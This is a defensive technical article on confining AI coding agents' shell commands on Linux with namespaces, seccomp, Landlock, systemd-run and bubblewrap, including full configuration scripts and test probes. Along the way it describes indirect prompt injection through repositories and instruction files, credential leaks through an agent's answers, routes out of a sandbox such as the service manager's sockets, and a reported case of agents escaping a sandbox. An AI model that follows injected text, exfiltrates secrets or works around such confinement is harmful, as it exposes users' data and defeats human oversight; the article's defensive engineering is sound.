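# Sandboxing AI-generated shell commands on Linux

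## What must be confined, and the Linux mechanisms that do it

Sandboxing is running a program under enforced limits on what it can read, change and contact. Web browsers have long sandboxed the pages they load, because those pages contain code from unknown sources. AI agents are a second large use. In an AI agent, a language model chooses the actions and ordinary software carries them out. In agents that write programs, the usual action is a shell command, a line of text such as `pytest` or `pip install` that the computer executes at once, often before anyone has read it. The sandbox is the set of limits around that command, and the host is the machine and operating system that those limits should protect.

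Linux offers several ways to confine AI-generated shell commands. The tools systemd-run and bubblewrap confine a single command from outside, while Landlock lets a program restrict itself. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two coding agents, include their own sandboxes. A virtual machine runs the commands in a separate operating system from the host's. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran the agents in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his own network and university and treats the result as anecdotal.

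### From model output to a running command

The step from text to action is short. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe it for general-purpose assistants, and coding agents work in the same loop. The agent's runtime (the ordinary software around the model) collects its standing instructions and the user's request in a list of messages and sends the list to the model. The model returns text. Suppose the text has the form of a tool call, for example:

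```
{"tool": "shell", "command": "pytest -q"}
```

The runtime parses the model's tool call, runs the named tool with the given argument, appends the tool's printed output to the input list, and sends the longer list to the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a fixed number of steps.

To run the command, the runtime starts a shell as a child process, which on Linux inherits the runtime's user account, group memberships and environment variables. The kernel carries out every file, network and process operation, and according to Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, it checks an ordinary process's permissions using the process's user and group IDs. Those IDs are the same whether a person typed the command or a model generated it. So a command from the agent can read the user's SSH keys, edit the user's shell configuration files, and connect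 to any address the user could reach. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, starts from this inheritance.

### Where harm comes from, and what it can reach

A command can do damage without anyone intending it. The model may misread an ambiguous request, drift from an earlier instruction in a long session, or invent a package name under which someone has published malware. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls the first two "unintentional prompt injection", a confusing label for mistakes.

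Prompt injection in the usual sense needs an adversary, who hides instructions in text that a model reads and then follows as if the user had given them. Chhabra and colleagues call it direct when the person at the keyboard is the attacker and indirect when the attacker controls third-party material that the agent processes. The indirect kind is the main worry for coding agents, because the loop puts file contents and tool output into the same message list as the user's request. According to NVIDIA, the likely carriers are repositories, pull requests, git histories, instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, and replies from MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools and data.

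A model can also exceed what anyone authorised while pursuing its assigned task, with no outsider involved. Prasakis cites the OpenAI agents that, in July 2026, escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Prasakis argues that it doesn't matter why an agent turns hostile. His threat model treats the agent itself as the adversary and assumes that it has full privileges inside the sandbox. He is right about what to forbid, since a read-only directory stops accidents and attacks alike, but the cause affects how strong the limits must be. A mistaken command fails when it is blocked. An agent that follows injected instructions, or keeps trying to complete its task, may search for gaps, so the sandbox must also guard against flaws that no accident would trigger, such as a bug deep in the kernel.

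The same paper distinguishes two things that a sandbox protects. The first is the host's files and running programs, which a command could delete, alter or infect. The second is everything on the other side of the network connection, along with any data in the sandbox that could be sent over it. A command can send the user's source code to a stranger or attack a stranger's server from the user's machine.

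The two need different limits, and one set can hold while the other fails. A virtual machine that shares the user's whole home directory and has an open network connection protects the host's kernel very well but doesn't protect the SSH keys at all. A command that has no network access but can write anywhere in the home directory can't send anything out directly, but it can leave behind a file that an unconfined program executes later.

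Data can still leave the sandbox after the network is cut, because a command's output goes back to the model and the agent may repeat it in its answers. In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the red team describes six months of tests on a range of agents. Even where network controls blocked direct transfers, the testers obtained credentials through the chat interface because the agent could read them. The remedy is to keep secrets out of the sandbox.

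### Why checking the text of a command fails

An obvious safeguard is to inspect each command before it runs. The agent's software can compare it with an allowlist (a list of permitted items, with everything else refused), or a second model can judge whether it looks harmful. Suppose that an agent is working in `~/work/app`, its workspace, meaning the project directory in which it may work. It writes a clean-up script, `scripts/clean.sh`, containing this line:

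```
rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*
```

It then asks to run `sh scripts/clean.sh`. Both the command and the script look reasonable. But if `BUILD_DIR` is unset, the shell replaces the variable with nothing, the script's delete command becomes `rm -rf /*`, and it deletes every file that the user has permission to delete. A filter on the command's text can't catch this, because the variable's value exists only while the script runs. In a sandbox where only the workspace is writable, the same bug can delete only the project, which the user can restore from a remote copy of the repository.

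Ordinary development commands have the same property. `pytest` imports and executes the test files it finds, whatever they contain. NVIDIA's red team regards `pytest` and `npm install` (the JavaScript counterpart of `pip install`) as equivalent to arbitrary command execution once an attacker influences their input, and adds that a model judging the commands is inclined to approve them because they are routine. An allowlist that lets a coding agent do its job has to include them. As the earlier guidance explains, an application can intercept a tool call before it starts, but once a subprocess has control, the application can neither observe nor stop it. Written rules for the model are weaker still because, as Pirch and colleagues point out, a security instruction in an agent's configuration works only through the model, and later text can override it.

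The kernel is better placed to enforce limits because, whatever a script contains, it can open a file or a connection only through a system call (a program's request to the kernel). The kernel can refuse that request to every process in the sandbox, however the process started. Text checks still have a small role. In the first guidance, NVIDIA considers command lists redundant when operating-system limits are in place, but useful if the sandbox is misconfigured. The later post still recommends a strict list of permitted executables wherever an agent must have a shell. Such a list would do little to restrict a coding agent, since it would include Python.

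### The mechanisms in the kernel

User accounts are the oldest limit. The root account, which has user ID 0, bypasses all of the kernel's permission checks, and every other account is subject to them. Giving the agent its own account keeps it away from files that only the user may read, but the user must then arrange shared access to the project. CS50's *capabilities*, a copy of the manual page hosted by Harvard's CS50 course, says that Linux has divided root's power since version 2.2 into units called capabilities, which an administrator can switch on and off separately. Mounting filesystems depends on one of them. A test run needs none of them, and a sandbox can drop them all.

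A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one resource. In the wording of Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)*, the processes appear to have "their own isolated instance of the global resource". Linux has eight types, and four of them carry most of the weight in a sandbox:

- A mount namespace has its own arrangement of directories, so that `~/.ssh` can exist on the host and be absent from the sandbox.
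- A process (PID) namespace has its own process numbers. A command inside it cannot see or signal the user's other programs.
- A network namespace has its own devices, routing tables, firewall rules and port numbers, as Linux man-pages' *network_namespaces(7)* sets out. A fresh one has no link to the outside, and this makes it the simplest way to deny a command the network.
- A user namespace has its own user IDs and capabilities. An ordinary user can be root inside it and remain an ordinary user outside.

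User namespaces let a process create the other types of namespace without administrator rights. Creating any other type requires a powerful capability, but since Linux 3.8 any process may create a user namespace, and it receives a full set of capabilities inside it. If a program requests a user namespace and others in one call, the kernel creates the user namespace first, which gives the caller the capabilities it needs over the others. These capabilities apply only within the namespace. Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)* lists setting the system clock, loading a kernel module and creating a device as examples of operations they don't permit.

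Programs on one machine can also communicate through sockets that appear as files, which a network namespace does not hide. If the directory holding such a socket is visible in the sandbox, a command may be able to reach the service behind it, and a service running outside the sandbox may then act on the command's behalf. Blocking network access therefore depends partly on which directories are visible in the sandbox.

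A sandbox can build its filesystem inside a mount namespace. A bind mount makes an existing directory visible at another path. The files there are the originals, not copies (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*), so a change made through the bind mount changes the original. If the bind mount is read-only, a command can use the Python installation in `/usr` but cannot alter it. When a command needs to write files that nobody needs to keep, the sandbox can mount a tmpfs, a temporary filesystem in memory whose contents disappear when the system unmounts it. A tmpfs mounted over the home directory also hides the files beneath it.

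Seccomp is a kernel filter that restricts which system calls a process may make, which shrinks the part of the kernel that a hostile program can reach. A program passes a file's name to the kernel as a pointer, and a seccomp filter cannot follow pointers, so it can forbid opening files altogether but cannot permit one path while refusing another. Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox", only a tool for people who build them.

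Landlock lets a process, even an unprivileged one, permanently restrict its own access to files, which are specified by path, and to some network operations. Salaün writes in the Landlock documentation that every child process inherits these restrictions and that no process can remove them, only add more. The network rules apply to port numbers, so a rule can allow outgoing connections to port 443, the port for encrypted web traffic, but cannot allow one website and block another.

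None of this prevents a runaway test from filling the memory, but cgroups can. Linux man-pages' *cgroups(7)* describes them as groups of processes whose resource use the system can limit and monitor. A sandbox can put a command and all its descendants into one cgroup with limits on memory, processor time and the number of processes.

### One kernel or two

A container is a group of processes with its own namespaces and filesystem image. From inside, it looks like a separate machine, but its system calls go to the host's kernel, as do those of processes confined by bubblewrap or Landlock. Every limit described so far therefore depends on the kernel having no exploitable flaws. NVIDIA reasons that an agent's commands, being arbitrary code, can attack a kernel flaw directly, and that one successful attack gives them control of the whole host.

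A virtual machine has its own kernel, which handles the system calls of commands run inside it. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out through the program that runs the virtual machine. A microVM is a small virtual machine with few virtual devices that starts quickly. Prasakis notes that Amazon's cloud runs customers' code in microVMs. gVisor is a middle option between sharing the host's kernel and using a virtual machine. It handles system calls in its own kernel, which runs as an ordinary process. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but says its guarantees may be weaker than those of full virtualisation.

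The ranking covers only protection of the host. A second kernel does not protect data that the user has copied into the virtual machine, or servers that the machine can reach. Prasakis also cautions that security depends on the implementation as well as the architecture, and he leaves open how policy-based sandboxes on a shared kernel compare with virtual machines under a given threat model.

### The NVIDIA controls as a yardstick

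The red team's guidance names three controls as mandatory, and they make a workable standard for comparing sandboxes.

The first is control of network egress, meaning outgoing connections. A sandboxed process should need manual approval to open any connection that isn't on a narrow allowlist. The list can work by port or address, or through an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that all outgoing connections must pass through and that can refuse them. NVIDIA also advises restricting name lookups to trusted servers, because a lookup can itself carry data out.

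The second control blocks writes outside the workspace. A home directory contains many files that other programs later run or read as configuration, such as the shell's start-up file, git's settings and the programs in `~/.local/bin`. A command that can change one of these files can run code outside the sandbox later, when another program uses the file.

The third blocks writes to configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace. Coding agents read settings from the project directory, and some of those settings, such as hooks, contain commands that the agent runs at set moments, often outside any sandbox. NVIDIA wants users to edit these files by hand, with no option to approve an agent's edit. This is the awkward one to implement because it requires read-only files inside a writable directory.

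Six further controls are recommendations:

- Block reads outside the workspace.
- Sandbox the whole development environment, including hooks and helper programs, where many products confine only the shell.
- Use virtualisation to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's.
- Ask the user afresh each time an action would break the limits, and never store the answer, even though people tire of prompts.
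- Supply each task with only the secrets that it needs, in place of the user's full set.
- Destroy or rebuild the sandbox regularly, so that code and credentials do not pile up in it.

The list is based on the team's experience, and the guidance gives no figures for how often each control stopped an attack. Blocking reads of private files, which the guidance makes optional, should be mandatory, like the other three controls, when a command has network access. Such reads do little harm if nothing can leave the sandbox, but some tasks need a connection, and the team's later tests found credentials leaving through the agent's answers.

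NVIDIA's later post recommends limiting an agent's writes to locations from which nothing executes. That does not fit coding agents, because they write code that the developer will sooner or later run, perhaps outside the sandbox. Kernel limits cannot determine whether that code is safe, so somebody has to review the changes first or run the code in a sandbox too.

### Two commands

Two commands for the project in `~/work/app` illustrate these requirements. The project has its own Python environment in `.venv`, so packages are installed in the workspace rather than in the system's Python.

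```
cd ~/work/app
.venv/bin/python -m pytest
.venv/bin/python -m pip install --no-cache-dir -r requirements.txt
```

The first command runs the project's tests, and the second installs the packages listed in `requirements.txt` from the Python Package Index, a package registry. The `--no-cache-dir` option stops pip from keeping downloads under `~/.cache`, which is outside the workspace.

| | Test run | Package installation |
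|---|---|---|
| Must read | the project, Python, system libraries | `requirements.txt`, `.venv`, Python, system libraries |
| Must write | the project and `/tmp` | `.venv` and `/tmp` |
| Must contact | nothing | the package registry |
| Needs secrets | no | no, for a public registry |
| Runs code from | the project and its installed packages | pip, and the build scripts of some packages |

The test run is easy to confine. It doesn't need network access, so it can run in an empty network namespace. The sandbox can keep the project and `/tmp` writable and either mount everything else read-only or leave it out.

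The installation is harder to confine because it combines a network connection with code from strangers. Packages that arrive as source can run their own build scripts during installation. Pip's option `--only-binary :all:` refuses such packages, but the installed code still runs later, when the tests import it. NVIDIA recommends allowing installation only from validated repositories and blocking installs from arbitrary addresses by default. An allowlist that includes the registry partly implements this. As the table shows, the installation does not need the project's source code, so a sandbox can withhold it. A build script that can reach the registry then has no valuable user data to send. The tests need the source, but they can run without a network connection.

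## systemd-run: one command as a restricted temporary service

Most Linux distributions already include systemd-run, a tool that can confine the test run. It is part of systemd, the service manager that starts, supervises and stops background services on those distributions. Administrators describe each service in a configuration file, called a unit, and can list restrictions there. With systemd-run, they can apply the same restrictions to a single command. systemd then runs the command as a transient unit, a temporary service that exists only for that command and needs no handwritten file.

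### From the call to the exit code

systemd-run passes the caller's command and settings to the service manager. The manager creates a unit with a name such as `run-19945.service`, puts it in its own cgroup and starts a child process. The child sets up the namespaces, changes to the requested user account and installs the system call filter. It executes the command only after these steps, so the command never runs unconfined.

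Unlike an ordinary child process, the command doesn't inherit the environment variables of the agent's runtime, because its parent is the service manager. An API key stored in one of those variables stays out of the sandbox. `--setenv` passes a chosen variable to the command, but it is unsuitable for secrets because unprivileged programs can read a unit's variables from the service manager, according to Arch Linux's *systemd.exec*, the manual page for most of the settings below.

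Left to its defaults, systemd-run returns as soon as the command has started, and the output goes to the system log. An agent needs the output and the exit code. The manual page *systemd-run(1)* lists the options for this:

- `--pipe` connects the command's input, output and error streams to those of systemd-run and waits for the command to end.
- `--wait` also waits, and prints a summary with the running time and the exit code. `--quiet` suppresses the summary, which the model doesn't need.
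- `--collect` unloads the unit even if the command failed. Failing tests are routine, and without this option every failed unit stays in memory until someone clears it.
- `--service-type=exec` makes systemd-run report an error if the program can't start. The default type counts the start as successful before the program has loaded.

systemd-run normally returns the command's own exit code, so the agent receives pytest's usual 1 when a test fails. But it returns 0 whenever systemd considers the exit clean, which by default includes a service ended by a termination signal. A 0 therefore means the tests passed only if the output also includes pytest's closing summary.

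One default is dangerous for AI-generated commands. The service manager replaces variables written with a dollar sign before it starts the command. Take this harmless clean-up:

```
sh -c 'BUILD_DIR=out; rm -rf "${BUILD_DIR}"/*'
```

The service manager replaces variables in the command before the shell runs it. If the command sets a variable to a directory path and then deletes files under that path, the variable is not yet set when the service manager replaces it with nothing, so the shell deletes from the root directory. The option `--expand-environment=no`, available since systemd version 254, turns the replacement off.

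### A separate account

The first restriction is a user account that owns nothing of value. Suppose that the developer's account is `alice`, so that the project is at `/home/alice/work/app`. An administrator creates a second account, `agent`, and gives both accounts access to the project's present and future files:

```
sudo useradd --system --no-create-home --shell /usr/sbin/nologin agent
sudo setfacl -R  -m u:agent:rwX,u:alice:rwX /home/alice/work/app
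sudo setfacl -dR -m u:agent:rwX,u:alice:rwX /home/alice/work/app
```

With `--uid=agent`, the service manager runs the command as the user `agent`. A separate account is useful because it still protects files when another setting fails. If a mount restriction is mistyped or has no effect on a particular machine, ordinary file permissions still prevent the command from reading Alice's private keys. *Admin Hardening Options*, a guide from a project that sandboxes coding agents on shared research computers, also recommends such accounts, but on the weaker ground that bubblewrap can never keep a process from accessing its own user's files. That is an overstatement, since a process can't open a file that is missing from its mount namespace.

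Running the command as `agent` doesn't stop it from reading files that every user may read. The command also has the account's group memberships, so the administrator must keep `agent` out of groups that grant elevated privileges, such as `sudo` or `docker`.

systemd can invent an account for the duration of one run, with `DynamicUser=yes`. That suits a service without files of its own, but the Arch Linux manual advises against combining it with `BindPaths=`, which the project needs. Files that the command leaves in the project would belong to a user number that systemd may later give to a different service.

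A program such as `sudo` runs with root's rights no matter who starts it. `NoNewPrivileges=yes` prevents this for the command and all its descendants, because the kernel no longer grants them extra rights when they execute such a program. It does not affect processes that another service starts at the command's request.

### What the command can write and read

`ProtectSystem=` has three levels. The value `yes` makes `/usr` and the boot directories read-only, `full` adds `/etc`, and `strict` makes the entire directory tree read-only apart from `/dev`, `/proc` and `/sys`. ArchWiki rates `strict` very high for both protection and the likelihood of breaking something. The risk of breakage matters little for a test run, since tests need to write to only a few places.

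Under `strict` alone, a command can still read every file that its account may read, including world-readable files in Alice's home directory if the directory itself is open to other accounts. `ProtectHome=tmpfs` hides the home directories by mounting empty, read-only temporary filesystems over `/home`, `/root` and `/run/user`. `BindPaths=/home/alice/work/app` then makes the project visible again at its usual path, and writable. The simpler value `ProtectHome=yes` also hides the home directories, but `BindPaths=` can't make a project inside them visible again.

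Some Python installations break at this point. `.venv/bin/python` is usually a link to an interpreter elsewhere, and if a version manager put that interpreter in Alice's home directory, the link is now broken. Listing the interpreter's directory in `BindReadOnlyPaths=` fixes the link.

For a project outside the home directories, say in `/srv/app`, `ReadWritePaths=/srv/app` exempts the directory from `ProtectSystem=strict` without moving or hiding anything. The example doesn't need this setting because `BindPaths=` already creates a writable mount.

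NVIDIA's third mandatory control requires read-only files inside the writable workspace, and `ReadOnlyPaths=` provides them. Two directories in the project deserve it:

- `.git` contains hooks, scripts that git runs at set moments. A hook that the tests had altered would run under Alice's account the next time she committed a change.
- `.venv` contains `activate`, a script that many developers load into their own shell. Tests only need to read this directory. Python tries to save compiled files there, but carries on if it can't.

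The agent's own settings directory belongs on the list too, and it should exist before the run. If a path is missing and its entry starts with a minus sign, systemd skips the entry, and the command can then create the directory and fill it. Without the minus sign, a missing path stops the unit from starting, which is safer.

`PrivateTmp=yes` gives the command its own `/tmp` and `/var/tmp`. Both stay writable under `ProtectSystem=strict`, the command can't see other programs' temporary files there, and systemd deletes the contents when the unit stops. The files occupy the host's disk during the run. `PrivateTmp=disconnected` puts them in a new tmpfs instead.

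The `/proc` directory lists running processes with their command lines, which sometimes contain passwords. `ProtectProc=invisible` hides other users' processes. Since version 257, `PrivatePIDs=yes` goes further by giving the command its own process namespace.

The command can still read the rest of the system, including `/etc`, `/opt`, `/srv`, `/var` and any data disks under `/mnt`, as far as file permissions allow. `InaccessiblePaths=/mnt` blocks one directory, and an administrator can add others, but any directory left off the list stays readable. bubblewrap can instead start with an empty filesystem and add only chosen directories. If the host mounts a disk while the command is running, the disk also appears in the sandbox, and it can be writable even below a directory that systemd has made read-only.

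### The network and the socket files

The test run needs no network access, so `PrivateNetwork=yes` puts it in a new network namespace that contains only a loopback device, which programs on the same machine use to connect to each other. Tests can still start a small web server and connect to it, but they can't connect anywhere else, including to servers on the host's own loopback device.

`RestrictAddressFamilies=` limits the kinds of socket a process can create. With the value `AF_UNIX`, the command can create local sockets but not internet sockets. This deliberately overlaps with the empty network. The Arch Linux manual warns that some systems can't provide a private network, and that no unit should depend on that setting alone. A process can also obtain sockets in a few ways that the address-family filter doesn't cover, but the empty network makes those sockets useless. If the tests run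 a local web server, the value becomes `AF_UNIX AF_INET AF_INET6`, and the empty network is the only barrier left.

Neither setting blocks access to socket files, even when their directories are read-only. On many distributions, systemd's name-lookup service listens on a socket file under `/run`, so a command without network access can still leak data through the lookups that service makes for it. Docker's socket is worse because anyone allowed to use it effectively has root's powers.

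The most important service to cut off is the service manager itself. A command that can control it can have it start a new service outside the sandbox, with none of the restrictions. `NoNewPrivileges=` wouldn't help because the new process is not a descendant of the command. The sandbox therefore has to hide the sockets of both the system manager and the manager that systemd runs for each logged-in user.

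`ProtectHome=tmpfs` hides `/run/user`, which contains the per-user manager's sockets. The separate account also protects Alice's manager, which rejects requests from `agent`. Programs reach the system manager mainly through the system message bus, and `InaccessiblePaths=/run/dbus` blocks the directory containing its socket. Even without that setting, the system manager normally requires an administrator's authorisation for requests from `agent`, but a permissive local rule could waive this requirement.

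On machines where nobody needs per-user services, *Admin Hardening Options* recommends disabling them by masking the unit `user@.service`. It requires this where Landlock is the only sandbox. Users then lose their own background services and have to manually start some helpers, such as the agent that holds their encryption keys. On a desktop, where much of the graphical session depends on per-user services, hiding the sockets is the practical choice.

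### System calls, memory and time

`SystemCallFilter=@system-service` installs a seccomp filter that allows a predefined group of system calls commonly used by services. The group excludes calls such as those for mounting filesystems, setting the clock and rebooting. Because the filter is an allowlist, it blocks any call introduced by a future kernel until systemd's developers add that call to the group. By default, the kernel kills a process that makes a forbidden call. With `SystemCallErrorNumber=EPERM`, the call instead fails with a "not permitted" error, which a test can report and the agent can read. `SystemCallArchitectures=native` blocks calls made through non-native interfaces. This matters because a 64-bit processor can often run 32-bit programs too, whose calls have different numbers and may escape the filter. Attackers can still exploit flaws in the calls that the filter allows.

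The cgroup enforces the resource limits, which are documented in *systemd.resource-control(5)*. `MemoryMax=2G` sets a hard limit on the memory used by the command and its descendants. If they can't stay below it, the kernel kills processes inside the unit only. `MemorySwapMax=0` prevents them from using swap. The manual recommends a softer limit, `MemoryHigh=`, as the main control for services, because it slows processes down before any are killed. No users are waiting on a test run, so a hard limit is simpler here.

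`TasksMax=256` caps the combined number of processes and threads, which stops a script that keeps starting copies of itself. `CPUQuota=200%` would limit the run to the equivalent of two processors. `RuntimeMaxSec=10min` ends the unit after ten minutes and marks it as failed. When the main process exits normally, the service manager uses the cgroup to stop anything the command left running in the background.

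None of these limits covers disk space. A test that writes without end can fill the disk through the project directory.

### The finished command

Collected in a script, the settings look like this:

```
#!/bin/sh
# /usr/local/sbin/confine-test
app=/home/alice/work/app
exec /usr/bin/systemd-run --quiet --pipe --wait --collect \
  --service-type=exec --expand-environment=no \
  --uid=agent --working-directory="$app" \
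  -p NoNewPrivileges=yes \
  -p ProtectSystem=strict \
  -p ProtectHome=tmpfs \
  -p BindPaths="$app" \
  -p ReadOnlyPaths="$app/.git" \
  -p ReadOnlyPaths="$app/.venv" \
  -p PrivateTmp=yes \
  -p ProtectProc=invisible \
  -p PrivateNetwork=yes \
  -p RestrictAddressFamilies=AF_UNIX \
  -p InaccessiblePaths=/run/dbus \
  -p InaccessiblePaths=-/run/systemd/resolve \
  -p InaccessiblePaths=-/run/docker.sock \
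  -p SystemCallFilter=@system-service \
  -p SystemCallErrorNumber=EPERM \
  -p SystemCallArchitectures=native \
  -p MemoryMax=2G \
  -p MemorySwapMax=0 \
  -p TasksMax=256 \
  -p RuntimeMaxSec=10min \
  -- "$@"
```

The test run is then one line:

```
sudo confine-test /home/alice/work/app/.venv/bin/python -m pytest
```

The script solves a practical problem. Only an administrator may ask the system's service manager for a unit like this, but an agent's runtime works under Alice's account and can't type a password. Letting Alice run `systemd-run` through `sudo` without a password would be a serious mistake, since anything that runs as Alice could then start any command as root. An administrator can instead allow her to run this one script without a password:

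```
alice ALL=(root) NOPASSWD: /usr/local/sbin/confine-test
```

The script must be owned and writable only by root. The two dashes before `"$@"` mark the end of the options, so systemd-run always treats text from the model as part of the command, and that text can't add or change a setting.

With `--pipe`, the command receives output streams that are already open, but it may lack permission to reopen them because `agent` is a different account from Alice's. A script that writes to `/dev/stderr` by name can therefore fail, while `>&2` works.

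### Four harmless checks

Lyra, in *Stop Running Risky One-Off Commands as Root*, suggests testing such a policy with a harmless probe before trusting it with a real command. The advice is good, although the post's own examples run the untrusted script as root and leave the network open. Four probes cover the main restrictions here:

```
sudo confine-test touch /etc/probe
sudo confine-test sh -c 'touch /tmp/probe; ls /tmp'
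sudo confine-test ls -A /home/alice
sudo confine-test python3 -c \
  'import socket; socket.create_connection(("1.1.1.1", 443), 5)'
```

The write to `/etc` should fail with "Read-only file system". An ordinary account can't write to `/etc` anyway, so if the message is "Permission denied", the account's permissions stopped the write and `ProtectSystem=` is not working.

The write to `/tmp` should succeed, and the listing should show only `probe`. Afterwards, `ls /tmp/probe` on the host should find no such file. Linux Audit gives a shorter test of the same setting. With `PrivateTmp=yes`, `ls -l /tmp` prints only "total 0", even if the host's `/tmp` contains files.

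The listing of Alice's home directory should show only `work`, which contains the project. If names such as `.ssh` or `.bashrc` appear, `ProtectHome=` had no effect.

The connection should fail with "Address family not supported by protocol", the error from `RestrictAddressFamilies=`. To test the private network separately, an administrator can allow `AF_INET` in that setting for one run, and the error should then be "Network is unreachable". The same Python line should succeed outside the sandbox, because on an offline machine the connection would fail even without a sandbox.

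### The package installation

`pip install` needs a network connection, so it can't run with `PrivateNetwork=yes`. An address filter can replace that setting. `IPAddressAllow=` and `IPAddressDeny=` apply to all internet traffic of the unit's processes, in both directions. For each packet, the kernel checks the allow list first and lets the packet through if the address is on it. Otherwise it checks the deny list and drops the packet if the address matches. A packet that matches neither list passes, so an allow list blocks nothing unless `IPAddressDeny=any` is also set.

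Suppose that the office runs a mirror, a local copy of the package registry, at the address 10.20.0.8. A second script, `confine-install`, leaves out `PrivateNetwork=` and both `ReadOnlyPaths=` lines. It replaces the settings for `BindPaths=` and `RestrictAddressFamilies=` and adds three more:

```
  -p BindPaths="$app/.venv" \
  -p BindReadOnlyPaths="$app/requirements.txt" \
  -p "RestrictAddressFamilies=AF_UNIX AF_INET" \
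  -p IPAddressDeny=any \
  -p IPAddressAllow=10.20.0.8 \
```

The call names the mirror:

```
sudo confine-install /home/alice/work/app/.venv/bin/python -m pip install \
  --no-cache-dir --index-url https://pypi.office.example/simple/ \
  -r requirements.txt
```

The two bind mounts give pip and any build scripts access to only `.venv` and `requirements.txt` in the project directory, not the project's source code. If the requirements file installs the project itself, that installation will fail and has to be run separately, without a network.

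The filter also blocks queries to name servers, but pip can still find the mirror's address if it is listed in `/etc/hosts`, the machine's local table of hostnames.

Address filtering suits a mirror because a mirror has one fixed address with one known service behind it. Large public registries such as PyPI deliver packages through a content delivery network, whose machines serve many unrelated sites and whose addresses can change. An allowlist of today's addresses may break the installation next month. It also allows connections to the network's other customers, and an attacker could be one of them. Public registries are better filtered by domain name, which an egress proxy can check but this setting cannot.

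Allowing a command to contact a mirror also lets it contact every other service on the mirror's machine, because the filter doesn't distinguish ports. If the mirror runs on the developer's own machine, the matching entry is `localhost`, which opens every database and development server on the loopback device. If the mirror accepts uploads, a hostile build script can leave data there. Without a private network namespace, the command can also reach abstract Unix sockets, which have names but no files, so hiding directories doesn't block access to them.

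Where only the public registry is available, a weaker policy is to block the dangerous destinations and allow the rest. *Admin Hardening Options* takes this approach for research clusters, whose agents need papers and documentation from all over the web. Its example rules, which use the kernel's firewall, block internal networks, outgoing SSH connections and the address at which cloud machines fetch their own credentials. The guide accepts that a determined agent could send data out through any permitted encrypted connection. `IPAddressDeny=` can express the part about networks:

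```
  -p "IPAddressDeny=localhost link-local 10.0.0.0/8 172.16.0.0/12 192.168.0.0/16" \
```

If the machine's name server is in one of those ranges, its address must be listed in `IPAddressAllow=`. Blocking these ranges protects the internal network, but it is less strict than the narrow allowlist that NVIDIA requires. It is tolerable only because this sandbox contains so little data worth sending out.

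### Where the restrictions don't apply

A developer without administrator rights can call `systemd-run --user`, which uses the per-user service manager but offers weaker protection. This manager can't switch to another account, so the command runs as Alice, and only the mounts restrict its access to her files. The manager also passes its own environment variables to everything it starts. Settings that rely on namespaces work only inside a user namespace, which some administrators forbid. Several of these settings, including `ProtectHome=`, create one automatically, but the Arch Linux manual doesn't list `ProtectSystem=` among them, so the call should include `PrivateUsers=yes`. `ProtectProc=` isn't available with `--user`.

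The `--scope` option is easier to misuse. It creates a scope unit instead of a service, so systemd-run starts the command itself and the service manager only tracks the processes. The command inherits the caller's environment. Limits on memory, process count and IP addresses still work because they apply to the cgroup, but the settings for accounts, files, private networks and system calls don't. A scope can keep a build from exhausting the machine's memory, but it doesn't protect files.

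According to the same manual, systemd also turns off many settings without an error if the kernel lacks the mechanism behind them. `ProtectSystem=` does nothing if the service manager runs in a container that can't create mount namespaces. The address filter does nothing if the kernel doesn't support eBPF, small programs that the kernel runs at set points, and the address-family filter has no effect on 32-bit x86 machines. In each case, systemd-run still starts the command and returns its exit code, with no sign that a restriction is missing. The four checks are worth repeating on every new machine and after any change to the kernel or container.

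## bubblewrap: a filesystem that holds only what the command needs

An administrator has to install the systemd-run script, and the command can still read much of the system. bubblewrap avoids both problems. It is a small program, started as `bwrap`, that an ordinary user can run without a password. Each sandbox begins with an empty filesystem, and the caller adds the directories that the command needs. Flatpak, a system for distributing desktop applications, relies on bubblewrap, as do the Linux sandboxes of Codex and Claude Code.

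According to its README, Bubblewrap is a tool for building sandboxes and has no security policy of its own. How well it protects the host depends entirely on its arguments, so a command that starts with `bwrap` isn't necessarily well confined. Some programs use it for purposes other than security. Debian's *bubblewrap kernel requirements* gives the example of Steam, which uses bwrap to run some games with a predictable set of libraries.

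### From an empty root to a running command

Mounting a directory normally takes administrator rights, which Alice doesn't have. bwrap therefore creates a user namespace and uses its capabilities there to set up a mount namespace. It then builds the sandbox in this order:

1. It mounts an empty tmpfs as the new root directory, which the host can't see.
2. It works through the filesystem options from left to right and creates any missing parent directories on the way.
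3. It detaches the host's own directory tree, so that only the listed mounts remain.
4. It gives up its capabilities and starts the command. As with `NoNewPrivileges=yes`, programs such as `sudo` can't give the command root's rights.

The Arch Linux manual page *BWRAP(1)* states that bwrap returns the command's exit status. But bwrap also returns 1, pytest's code for failed tests, when it can't build the sandbox. The agent's runtime should look for an error message beginning with `bwrap:` before it reports failed tests to the model.

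Stopping is safer than carrying on without a restriction that the machine can't provide, as systemd often does. However, bwrap skips options ending in `-try` if they fail. It also continues after some setup steps have failed if it is run with `--not-a-security-boundary`, so a sandbox for an agent should never use that flag. NewReleases' *github containers/bubblewrap v0.12.0* lists the flag among the additions of August 2026.

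### The test run

This script runs the project's tests:

```
#!/bin/sh
# /usr/local/bin/bwrap-test
app=/home/alice/work/app
exec /usr/bin/bwrap \
  --unshare-user --unshare-all --disable-userns \
  --new-session --die-with-parent \
  --clearenv --setenv PATH /usr/bin \
  --setenv HOME /tmp --setenv LANG C.UTF-8 \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib \
  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
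  --proc /proc \
  --dev /dev \
  --size 1073741824 --tmpfs /tmp \
  --bind "$app" "$app" \
  --ro-bind "$app/.git" "$app/.git" \
  --ro-bind "$app/.venv" "$app/.venv" \
  --remount-ro / \
  --chdir "$app" \
  -- "$@"
```

Alice, or an agent running under her account, calls it without `sudo`:

```
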